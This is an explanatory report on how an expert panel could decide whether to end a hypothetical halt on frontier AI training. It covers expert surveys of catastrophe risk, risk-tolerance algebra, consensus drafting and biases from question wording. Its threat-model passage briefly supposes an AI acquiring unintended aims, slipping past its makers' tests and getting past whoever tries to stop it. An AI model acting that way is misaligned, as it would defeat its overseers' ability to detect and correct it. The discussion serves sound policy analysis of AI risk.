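# How an expert panel can reach a verdict when AI researchers disagree about catastrophic risk

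## What the panel is asked and how far apart the experts are

An expert panel is a group of qualified people whom a government or an international body appoints to judge a technical question it has to act on, such as whether a drug is safe enough to sell or a reactor safe enough to restart. Artificial intelligence (AI) could raise a similar question. Suppose governments have halted frontier training, the training of AI models more capable than any that exist, for fear that such models could cause a catastrophe. A panel of AI researchers and other specialists must decide whether training may resume. All its members know the field and have read the same evidence, but one puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten thousand and another at one in twenty.

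No government has yet ordered such a halt, but many of the people who might sit on the panel support slowing down. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. But a panel cannot infer from this support how dangerous the next model would be, and the experts disagree widely on that question.

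### Probability, odds and orders of magnitude

Suppose a drum holds 10,000 lottery tickets, some of them red. Anna believes that one ticket is red, and Ben believes that 100 are. Anna therefore puts the probability of drawing a red ticket at 0.01%, and Ben puts it at 1%. Odds compare the number of red tickets with the number of other tickets, so Anna's odds are 1 to 9,999 and Ben's are 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p). The two numbers are close when p is small, so a probability of 0.01 gives odds of 0.0101, but a probability of 0.9 gives odds of 9. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so Anna's and Ben's probabilities are two orders of magnitude apart.

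Anna's and Ben's estimates differ by only 0.99 percentage points. But if a red ticket stands for an event that kills a tenth of the world's roughly 8 billion people, multiplying each probability by 800 million deaths gives 80,000 expected deaths for Anna and 8 million for Ben. A precaution that seems excessive under Anna's estimate can therefore seem justified under Ben's. This is why the ratio between two estimates usually matters more to a panel than the difference in percentage points.

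In this report, "the concerned camp" means people who give AI catastrophe a high probability, and "the sceptical camp" means people who give it a low one. The labels are not judgements about who is right.

### What the experts estimate

The best recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which gives the Forecasting Research Institute forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the panel began with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The institute also puts its questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts, mostly short-term ones about politics and economics.

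Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and dealt with catastrophe, which the institute defined as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of those years. The experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause such an event in two different worlds. In the slow one AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, by 2030, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

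| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says rapid progress raises the risk roughly fivefold. That matches the figures for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. The highest figure in the table is 125 times the lowest, even though every figure is the median answer of the same group of people. Two panel members could share every belief about AI and still give estimates a hundred times apart if one was thinking of slow progress up to 2030 and the other of rapid progress up to 2100.

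So some of the disagreement may be an illusion, but the medians also hide real disagreement. A median is the middle answer when all the answers are listed in order of size, and it doesn't depend on how far away the others are. Five experts who answer 4%, 5%, 5%, 5% and 6% have a median of 5%, and so do five who answer 0.01%, 0.01%, 5%, 40% and 60%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in LEAP's first forecasts, disagreement between experts made up about half of all the variation, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half. Those forecasts included questions such as AI's share of US electricity use, on which there is at least some data. It would be surprising if the experts agreed more closely about the chance of a tenth of humanity dying.

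Surveys of AI researchers show more of the extremes. The best known dates from autumn 2023, and Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues published it in a journal in October 2025. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one of its questions, on the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A mean three times the median implies that a minority gave very high numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Grace and colleagues used several versions of the question and found that, depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad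 as extinction.

That fieldwork is three years old, a long time in AI. University College London ran a larger poll in the summer of 2024, before the arrival of models trained to reason at length. Tech Brew (2025) reported that of more than 4,200 researchers, 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw the two as about equal and 9% saw more risks. Researchers may have changed their minds by the November 2026 survey, in which a majority favoured slowing or stopping, but the results can't establish this because respondents were asked different questions in the two polls. A researcher can consistently expect AI to do more good than harm and want it to arrive more slowly.

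The surveys may not reflect what the field as a whole believes. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take the 2023 survey. He read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took the point of view of people who already believe in existential risk. If others declined for the same reason, the published figures overstate how concerned researchers are. Self-selection can shift a result substantially. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the answers to nearly the same question from the audience of an event about AI risk at Harvard. Before the event began, their median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% for the researchers. The comparison is loose,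 because audience members are not AI researchers and the event came more than two years later. Still, whoever chooses a panel's members largely determines its spread of estimates.

A panel cannot settle the disagreement by asking language models either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question. The median was 10.0%, and nine in ten models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a range of less than a factor of five. The models may agree because they were trained on similar data. If so, their agreement is weak evidence about the risk, and a panel that used it to break a deadlock would hide the experts' disagreement without resolving it.

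### Why the estimates differ

People often use the word "catastrophe" for different events. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover. Wave 9 asked about deaths, while the 2023 survey asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment and set no date. A permanent machine takeover that killed nobody would therefore count only in the survey, and a plague that killed a billion people before civilisation rebuilt itself would count only in Wave 9. Both produced a figure of 5%, but the match is a coincidence because the questions covered different events.

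How much experts disagree also depends heavily on the level of harm in question. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, the median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. There is little dispute at that level of harm, but disagreement grows as the harm becomes more severe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found the same pattern. Their median judgements of expected harm clustered together, but they disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. Experts can also agree on what will happen but disagree on whether to blame AI for it. In Wave 9, some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a disaster without it is hard to imagine, while others treated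 the main non-AI dangers as separate.

Definitions are the easiest part of the disagreement to clear up, but clearing them up will not end it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often differ widely on timing and risk. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts the premises in arguments about existential risk by type, also supports this. Forecasts made up 11% of all premises but 26% of those at the root of disagreements, and claims about cause and effect made up 29% and 40%. Value judgements had a smaller share at the root (11%, compared with 17% of all premises), as did definitions (4%, compared with 5%). This is fairly encouraging for a panel, because if the members mostly disagree about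 how the world works, evidence could in principle bring them closer.

One such belief is how fast AI will advance. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from Wave 8 of LEAP, conducted in April and May 2026. AGI here means roughly a system that beats nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A panel member who expects AGI in 2030 has much more reason to fear the next training run than one who expects it in the 2060s.

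Disagreement about the speed of AI progress can explain only part of the gap. The Wave 9 medians for the risk by 2100 are 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. If we ignore the scenarios in between, a panel member who gives rapid progress a 90% chance would estimate the risk at 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2%, and one who gives it a 10% chance would estimate 2.8%. These estimates differ by a factor of about three, even though the two members disagree almost as much as possible about how fast AI will progress. For their estimates to differ by a factor of a hundred, they must also disagree about what would happen in each scenario.

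The more steps an argument has, the further apart experts can end up on its conclusion. A typical path to catastrophe has several steps: AI surpasses humans at most work; it acquires aims that its makers did not intend; their tests miss this; it gains the means to kill on a vast scale; nobody stops it in time. Suppose a concerned expert gives each of these five steps a 75% chance, given the ones before, and a sceptic gives each 25%. The concerned expert ends up at 24% for catastrophe and the sceptic at 0.1%. They differ by a factor of three on each step but by a factor of 243 on the conclusion. These invented figures are not far from real ones. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that a concerned group gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 and a sceptical group gave 0.12%.

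Sceptics take such calculations as a reason to mistrust any conclusion that needs many uncertain steps. Concerned experts reply that the calculations cover only one path to catastrophe, and that every additional path adds to the total probability. Grey and Segerie separate misuse by people, misaligned AI and the slower damage that AI may do to whole societies, and expect most real dangers to combine them. The second reply is that the steps are not independent. A system clever enough to acquire the means of mass killing is more likely to be clever enough to get past whoever tries to stop it, so someone who gives the last step a low probability may not be taking the earlier ones seriously. Both replies are fair, but neither establishes what the probabilities are.

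The experts also disagree about where to start. A sceptic starts from base rates, the frequency of similar events in the past. The 1918 influenza killed between 50 and 100 million people, by the figures in Grey and Segerie. That was roughly 3% to 6% of the world's population, which would fall short of Wave 9's definition, and no technology has ever come close to meeting it. A concerned expert gives this record little weight because it comes from a world without machines that outdo the best humans. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports more disagreement about dangers that lack a record, such as misalignment, than about those that have one, such as cybercrime. Nobody can check which experts have better judgement because, as Sarma and colleagues note, the field still lacks forecasts with known outcomes.

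Finally, the experts disagree about how the rest of society will respond to AI. In their written reasons for Wave 9, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as such a restriction because the models were already out. An optimist can still take the suspension as proof that governments react, while a pessimist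 can answer that it came after the release.

### The case each camp would make

The case for concern, as a panel would hear it in 2026, rests on the automation of AI research. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to it, and warns of a real risk that capabilities will advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Competition stops each company and each country from slowing down alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes this as a collective action problem in which even developers who fear the outcome keep racing. An existential mistake would allow no second attempt, so people could not learn from it as they ordinarily learn from accidents to make technology safe.

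Warnings of catastrophe carry more weight when they come from researchers who know AI systems well. In September 2026, the Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, a figure he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). The AI researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). But people who fear AI may also be more likely to choose safety work, so their agreement may be less independent than it looks.

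A panel member can be sceptical about catastrophe and still think AI is transformative. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving fast. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They think AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do, and that the gap is widening between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, many slow and obstructive human institutions stand between a brilliant model and the death of a tenth of humanity, and there is time to act. They want institutional reform and regard the resilience of society as the most neglected defence. They place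 themselves between the camps, but their arguments give a sceptical member strong support.

The sceptic's other argument is that waiting also does harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in Wave 10 the median expert forecast 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. The forecast for life expectancy in the United States in 2100 is 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. On Anna's estimate of 0.01%, which implies 80,000 expected deaths, the lives saved from those three diseases at the 2050 rate would outweigh the danger in about a month. On Ben's 1%, it would take seven years. The calculation is crude (slow progress is not the same as a halt, and it counts only the smallest event that qualifies as a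 catastrophe), and the same panel's median risk by 2100 is 10% with rapid progress, compared with 2% with slow progress. But it shows why a sceptic can regard a long halt as the reckless choice.

### Four ways to reach a verdict

A panel that contains both camps has four main ways to proceed. It can write a consensus report, which all or nearly all the members agree to sign. The nearest existing models are the International AI Safety Report and the work of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Alternatively, the members can take a majority vote and publish the dissents, which are signed statements by those who reject the verdict or its reasons. They can use structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure, designed to reduce known biases, for getting a probability from each member. Or they can set up an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree in advance on what evidence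 would change their minds and then look for it together.

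## Turning the dispute into a question the panel can answer

The panel has to decide whether one particular halt should end. "How likely is AI catastrophe?" is the wrong question for that, because an honest answer may not help the panel decide. A member who says 10% may be thinking of the whole century, of models with no safeguards, or of a country that ignores the halt and trains its own models. In the last case, the figure might be 10% whichever way the panel decided, so it wouldn't support either verdict.

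Published estimates have the same problem. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 of them in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* and generally read such figures as assuming business as usual, meaning that people go on reducing risks about as much as they did when the estimate was made. They suspect this assumption overstates the danger because it leaves out new technology and policy. A panel cannot simply borrow figures that rest on it, because the panel's job is to decide whether business as usual should continue.

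### Building the question

The panel first has to define the event. It could use the definition from Wave 9 or choose a milder or more severe event, as long as everyone estimates the same thing.

The question also has to name a period. Too short a period leaves out harm that takes years to develop, while too long a period leads members to blame this decision for things that later panels will decide. The end of 2050 is a reasonable compromise, though no date avoids both problems completely.

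Then the panel has to specify which training programme it would be permitting, who would run it, up to what scale and with which safeguards. It also has to say whether the permission covers one model or all the models that would follow, because small risks accumulate. Suppose the panel approves one model at a time and each adds a 0.4% risk of catastrophe, which is below a limit of 0.5%. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred approvals ends in catastrophe is 1 − 0.996^100, or about 33%. So the panel should either judge the whole programme at once or set a far lower limit for each model.

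People most often leave out the comparison. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that every option carries some risk. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that advanced AI might cure, and other technologies can become more dangerous while AI development is paused. He adds that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good. For example, training could move to places nobody inspects.

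In Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a catastrophe from any cause, and the median expert put the chance at 15% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in that case, but only about 30% if progress is slow. On these figures, most of the risk under slow progress comes from other causes, which a halt would not address.

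The panel therefore needs to estimate the added risk, which is the probability of catastrophe if training resumes minus the probability if the halt continues. It could ask each member, "What is the probability that, by the end of 2050, a catastrophe of any kind will have killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, (a) if this programme resumes with these safeguards, and (b) if the halt continues for another five years?" Counting every cause in both cases also means that members don't have to argue about whether AI was to blame. If a member thinks that AI would prevent more catastrophes than it caused, the added risk is negative, and that member should vote to resume, however terrible a catastrophe would be. A small difference between two uncertain numbers is itself very uncertain, so members should also explain where they think the difference comes from.

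A panel with a precise question knows that its members are disagreeing about the decision in front of them, but precision will not make them agree. Beard and colleagues describe two published estimates of the risk that laboratory work on influenza would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of an infection in the laboratory by the chance that biosecurity then fails, yet the results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

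### How much risk is too much

To reach a verdict, the panel needs an estimate of the probability of catastrophe and a tolerance, which is the highest probability at which it would still approve resumption. Simple algebra shows what the tolerance depends on.

Let B be the benefit of resuming if no catastrophe follows, and L the loss if one does, both measured against continuing the halt. Let p be the added probability of catastrophe. Resuming then brings an expected benefit of (1 − p) × B and an expected loss of p × L. It is worth doing only if

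(1 − p) × B > p × L.

Adding p × B to both sides gives B > p × (B + L), so the panel should resume only when

p < B/(B + L).

The right-hand side is the tolerance. If it is 0.5%, L must be 0.995/0.005 = 199 times B, so anyone who chooses that tolerance implicitly judges that the catastrophe would be 199 times as bad as a successful resumption would be good.

This derivation assumes that the halt carries no risk of catastrophe. If the probability of catastrophe under the halt is q, the limit on the added risk becomes (1 − q) × B/(B + L). With q at 1%, a tolerance of 0.5% falls to 0.495%, which is too small a change to matter here.

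Bostrom applies the formula in his paper. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, if it goes well, would raise this to 1,400. A launch with probability p of killing everyone at once then increases life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any p below about 97%. In the terms used here, L is 40 years and B is 1,360. If successful AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom counts only the length and quality of life of people who exist today. Anyone who also counts the generations that would never be born gets a much larger L and a much lower limit.

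The economist Charles Jones found that the answer also depends on how much people value becoming richer. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes a trade in his model in which consumption rises 50-fold but AI has a 1% chance each year of ending the world. Over 40 years, that adds up to a 33% chance of extinction. People should accept the trade if every doubling of consumption is worth the same to them, however rich they already are. They should be far more cautious about the same danger if the value of extra consumption falls off more steeply and has a ceiling, which many economists find more realistic. *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, connects the limit in such models with what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the "Faust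 parameter".

Even when a risk is below the tolerance, waiting can be the better choice if it would make the risk smaller. Suppose the added risk is 0.4% now, and another year of safety research would halve it but lose 5% of the benefit. With B set at 1 and L at 199, resuming now is worth 0.996 − 0.796 = 0.2. Waiting a year is worth 0.998 × 0.95 − 0.002 × 199, or about 0.55. The panel should wait, even though 0.4% is below the tolerance. In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best choice is usually to launch immediately or delay for a few years. Very slow safety progress is a reason not to wait, because waiting reduces the risk very little. Very fast progress is also a reason not to wait, because the risk soon becomes small.

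### Who sets the tolerance

Deciding how many cured diseases are worth a given chance of a billion deaths is a value judgement. Knowledge about neural networks can't settle it, and people who agree on every fact can still disagree. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A better forecast would not necessarily resolve their disagreement.

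It also matters who would enjoy B and who would suffer L. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. A company that keeps much of the profit and bears little of the loss should therefore not choose the tolerance. AI researchers on a panel have no special claim to choose it either. The choice belongs to whoever has the authority to impose and lift the halt, such as a legislature or the parties to a treaty. They should publish the tolerance and their reasons before the estimates come in, because otherwise they could pick one that gives the verdict they already wanted.

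Announcing the tolerance early lets members see which estimates lead to which verdict, and some may adjust theirs to get the verdict they want. But setting no tolerance is worse, because each member then applies a private one. A member who estimates the risk at 0.2% and would tolerate 0.1% votes to refuse, while one who estimates it at 5% and would tolerate 10% votes to approve. Anyone reading the result would conclude that the first member is more worried about AI, when the second thinks the risk is far higher.

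### The example panel

To compare the methods on the same numbers, imagine a panel of 21. Nine members put the added risk at 0.01%, four at 0.2% and eight at 5%. The government has set the tolerance at 0.5%. The highest estimate is 500 times the lowest, which sounds hopeless, but whether this matters depends on where the tolerance lies:

| Tolerance | L as a multiple of B | Members who approve |
|---|---|---|
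| Below 0.01% | More than 9,999 | None |
| Between 0.01% and 0.2% | 499 to 9,999 | 9 |
| Between 0.2% and 5% | 19 to 499 | 13 |
| Above 5% | Less than 19 | All 21 |

If the tolerance is below 0.01%, even the most sceptical member refuses. If it is above 5%, even the most concerned member approves. In either case the panel can reach a verdict without settling who is right about AI, and any sensible method will give the same one. The verdict depends on the choice of method only when the tolerance is between 0.01% and 5%, as it is for the example panel. A simple majority there would approve, but the plain average of the estimates is about 1.9%, nearly four times the tolerance, so a panel that used the average would refuse.

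The table also shows that the government doesn't have to know whether the catastrophe is 100, 199 or 400 times as bad as success is good, because no member's vote changes between 19 and 499.

A large disagreement can matter for one question and not for another. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) asked whether faster science does more good than harm if it also brings forward the day when terrorists can engineer viruses. He took his forecasts of the danger from a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters debated existential risks. By his estimate, the specialists' figures for added deaths per year were 20 times the superforecasters'. But in his model, faster science is worth it if civilisation survives and the added mortality stays below roughly 0.15% a year, and both groups' figures were below that. For extinction, the gap was 140-fold,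 and the verdict depended on whose figures were used. In one version of the model, the specialists' figures rule out faster science for anyone who thinks the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare, while under the superforecasters' figures only someone who valued the future enormously would object.

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (80,000 Hours, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, recommends essentially this test. In the same tournament, superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.3%, and specialists put it at 3%. Anyone using such figures should try both and see whether the decision changes. Karger also warns that the truth may not lie between the two groups' estimates, so even a verdict that all 21 panel members approve could be wrong.

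A panel in the middle zone can sometimes leave it by changing the programme. If stricter safeguards cut the eight concerned members' estimates from 5% to below 0.5%, all 21 would approve, assuming the safeguards did not reduce the benefit too much. Karger thinks people who disagree by an order of magnitude about risk may agree much more about what to do. A panel can check whether this is true of its own members with little effort.

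### When there is no verdict

Suppose the rules require 14 of 21 votes for a verdict in either direction. The example panel has 13 members below the tolerance and 8 above it, so it reaches no verdict. The outcome then depends on the default chosen by whoever drafted the rules. If the halt continues until the panel lifts it, training stays illegal. If the halt lapses on a fixed date unless the panel renews it, training resumes, even though the members and their estimates are the same.

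A default also gives one side a reason to stall. Concerned members can get what they want by never agreeing to anything if the halt continues by default, and sceptics can do the same if it lapses. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom notes that they propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. Such a treaty would keep the halt in place through any deadlock. In the example panel, too, the halt continues unless stated otherwise.

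The burden of proof affects how each member treats their own doubt. Suppose a member thinks that the added risk is 0.1% if a new safety test works and 2% if it doesn't, and is 90% sure that it works. The member's overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%, which is below the 0.5% tolerance, so the member should approve. But if developers must prove that the risk is below 0.5%, a 10% chance that it is really 2% may be enough for the member to refuse. If those who want to keep the halt must instead prove that the risk is above 0.5%, the same doubt doesn't affect the member's decision.

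There is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on the developers, who hold most of the evidence and would then have a reason to produce it. For much the same reason, drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe before they can sell it. The objection is that a tolerance of 0.5% already treats the catastrophe as 199 times as important as the benefit. Adding a heavy burden of proof counts the same caution twice and makes the real tolerance much lower than the one the government published.

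### How wording distorts the answers

A panel can know what it wants to ask and still ask a different question. In its first report on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But in the survey, it had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best match for what had happened.

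Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, used a volcano to explain the difference between the probability of an event and the percentage of experts who will say it happened. Suppose experts are asked what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano in Iceland has erupted since the question was asked. Everybody will know by then, so the true figure will be close to 0% or 100%. An expert who thinks an eruption slightly more likely than not should answer 100%, and one who thinks it slightly less likely should answer 0%, even though both think the probability of an eruption is near 50%.

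*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, found that the institute had mixed up three quantities. The institute asked for the share of panellists who would pick "rapid", described this in a footnote as the chance that the panel would pick it, and reported it in the main text as the chance of rapid progress. These quantities can differ widely. In an example similar to titotal's, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, expects 85% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and expects 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. That is the expert's best answer if the organisers score forecasts by squared error, as they did here, but the best answer under absolute error would be 20%.

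Hardly anyone does this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question. The institute corrected its text within weeks, and the report now gives 23% as the expected share of panellists, but we still can't know how respondents understood the question. The institute had a decent reason for its wording, because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, but anyone can count votes and score the forecasts. It also pointed out that its main findings did not depend on this question, one of 18. titotal accepts both points and would ask for the plain probability as well as a forecast that can be scored.

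At low probabilities the same mistake would be far more damaging. The example panel might ask what share of its members will say in 2050 that resuming training caused a catastrophe. A member of the middle group who puts the chance at 0.2%, but expects one stubborn colleague in 21 to say so regardless, should answer about 5%, which would make them look like a member of the concerned camp.

The choice of scale can distort answers even more. Karger describes a survey in which several hundred members of the public gave a median probability of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers then showed the same people eight or ten events with known small probabilities, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The median fell to 1 in 30 million. When they removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it, so the list also affected their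 answers.

Nobody had tried this on experts or superforecasters at the time. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on them, because most experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but the public's answers moved by a factor of 600,000, and a much smaller shift would move a member across the tolerance. A panel could easily check for the effect by asking each member for a percentage one week and a one-in-so-many chance the next, and by asking directly whether the risk is above or below 1 in 200.

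## Consensus reports

Suppose the example panel has agreed on its question, tested the wording and heard from all 21 members. The government now wants a single document. Panels traditionally produce one by revising a shared text until all or nearly all the members will sign it. Climate scientists have advised governments in this way since 1990, and both of the main international assessments of AI use a version of this method.

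### How a consensus text comes about

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the British government's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The rules for its first edition are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024).

Under those rules, the chair first decides what the text will cover, and that choice can remove a dispute before drafting begins. The resolution that created the United Nations' own AI panel of 40 experts excludes military uses of AI. If the example panel had the same limit, its members would never have to agree on whether AI makes war between nuclear powers more likely, although such a war could kill a tenth of humanity.

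A smaller group then writes a draft. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had a writing team of more than 30 people. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then went to an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to companies and civil society groups. The first draft has a lot of influence because a sentence usually stays unless a reviewer objects and proposes a better one.

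After the review, people negotiate the wording. The 2024 rules told the chair to seek consensus in the advisory panel. If that failed, the chair decided, and members who still disagreed could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, gives objectors much more power. Government delegates go through its summary for policymakers line by line, and a sentence stays in only if they all accept it. The UN's AI panel has no such stage, and according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, nobody at the UN reviews or approves its findings.

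Finally, the members sign the report, but signing can commit them to little. The UN panel's members affirm that they broadly agree with their report, but they don't have to endorse every point. The 2026 safety report has a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair or anyone in its writing or advisory groups. Such clauses are sensible in a long document, since hardly anyone would agree with every line. They would be a serious problem in a decision about resuming training, because a member could sign and later say that the verdict was the one point they did not endorse.

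Strict unanimity also favours mild sentences, because each member's chance of objecting adds to the chance that a sentence is blocked. Suppose each of 21 members has a 5% chance of objecting to a given sentence, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is 0.95^21, or about 34%. For a panel of 40, it is about 13%. If a milder sentence lowers each member's chance of objecting to 0.5%, all 21 accept it about 90% of the time. Real members influence one another, so these figures exaggerate the effect, but a larger panel will still tend to need milder sentences.

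### What happens to the disagreement

The example panel's estimates run from 0.01% to 5%, and redrafting won't change that. But the members can still find sentences they would all sign.

They can report only what everyone accepts. All 21 agree that the added risk is between 0.01% and 5%, and no narrower range would satisfy everyone. But this range is useless to a government with a tolerance of 0.5%, because the risk could be above or below that limit.

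They can also drop the numbers and write that resuming training "may" cause a catastrophe. A member who puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 can honestly sign that, and so can one who puts it at 1 in 20. The IPCC tries to prevent this by giving words numerical meanings, such as a probability below 10% for "very unlikely". This wouldn't help the example panel. All 21 members could sign the statement that a catastrophe is very unlikely, and most readers would find it reassuring, even though eight members believed the risk was ten times the tolerance.

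Panel members can instead write that experts differ. That is the most honest option, but it is equally true of a 20 to 1 split and an 11 to 10 split. Adding the range of estimates helps only a little, because a single eccentric could account for either end. If the members also report how many of them hold each estimate and why, they describe their disagreement accurately and give the government most of what it needs, but they still haven't reached a verdict.

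| Sentence | Members who could sign | Answers whether the risk is below 0.5%? |
|---|---|---|
| The added risk is between 0.01% and 5% | 21 | No |
| Resuming training may cause a catastrophe | 21 | No |
| A catastrophe is very unlikely (below 10%) | 21 | No |
| Experts differ about the added risk | 21 | No |
| The added risk is below 0.5% | 13 | Yes |
| The added risk is above 0.5% | 8 | Yes |

### The two international AI reports

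The UN panel first met in March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. The panel's members claim "broad consensus", and their mandate is to document both scientific agreement and disagreement.

In the summary, they write that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. Later they write that the risk of losing control grows significantly as AI agents (systems that act on their own to reach a goal) gain more freedom, and that present oversight cannot manage this risk adequately. They say that making sure agents behave as intended and stay controllable is an unsolved problem. But they give no probability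 of catastrophe, or range of probabilities, anywhere in the report.

The panel does give numbers elsewhere. In the chapter on economics, it notes that forecasts of AI's effect on growth span an order of magnitude, from less than 1% of extra productivity over ten years to a scenario of full automation in which output rises roughly tenfold. It also cites the median from a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, so it accepts expert opinion as evidence on a disputed question about the future. It could have treated catastrophe the same way, since comparable surveys of AI researchers already existed.

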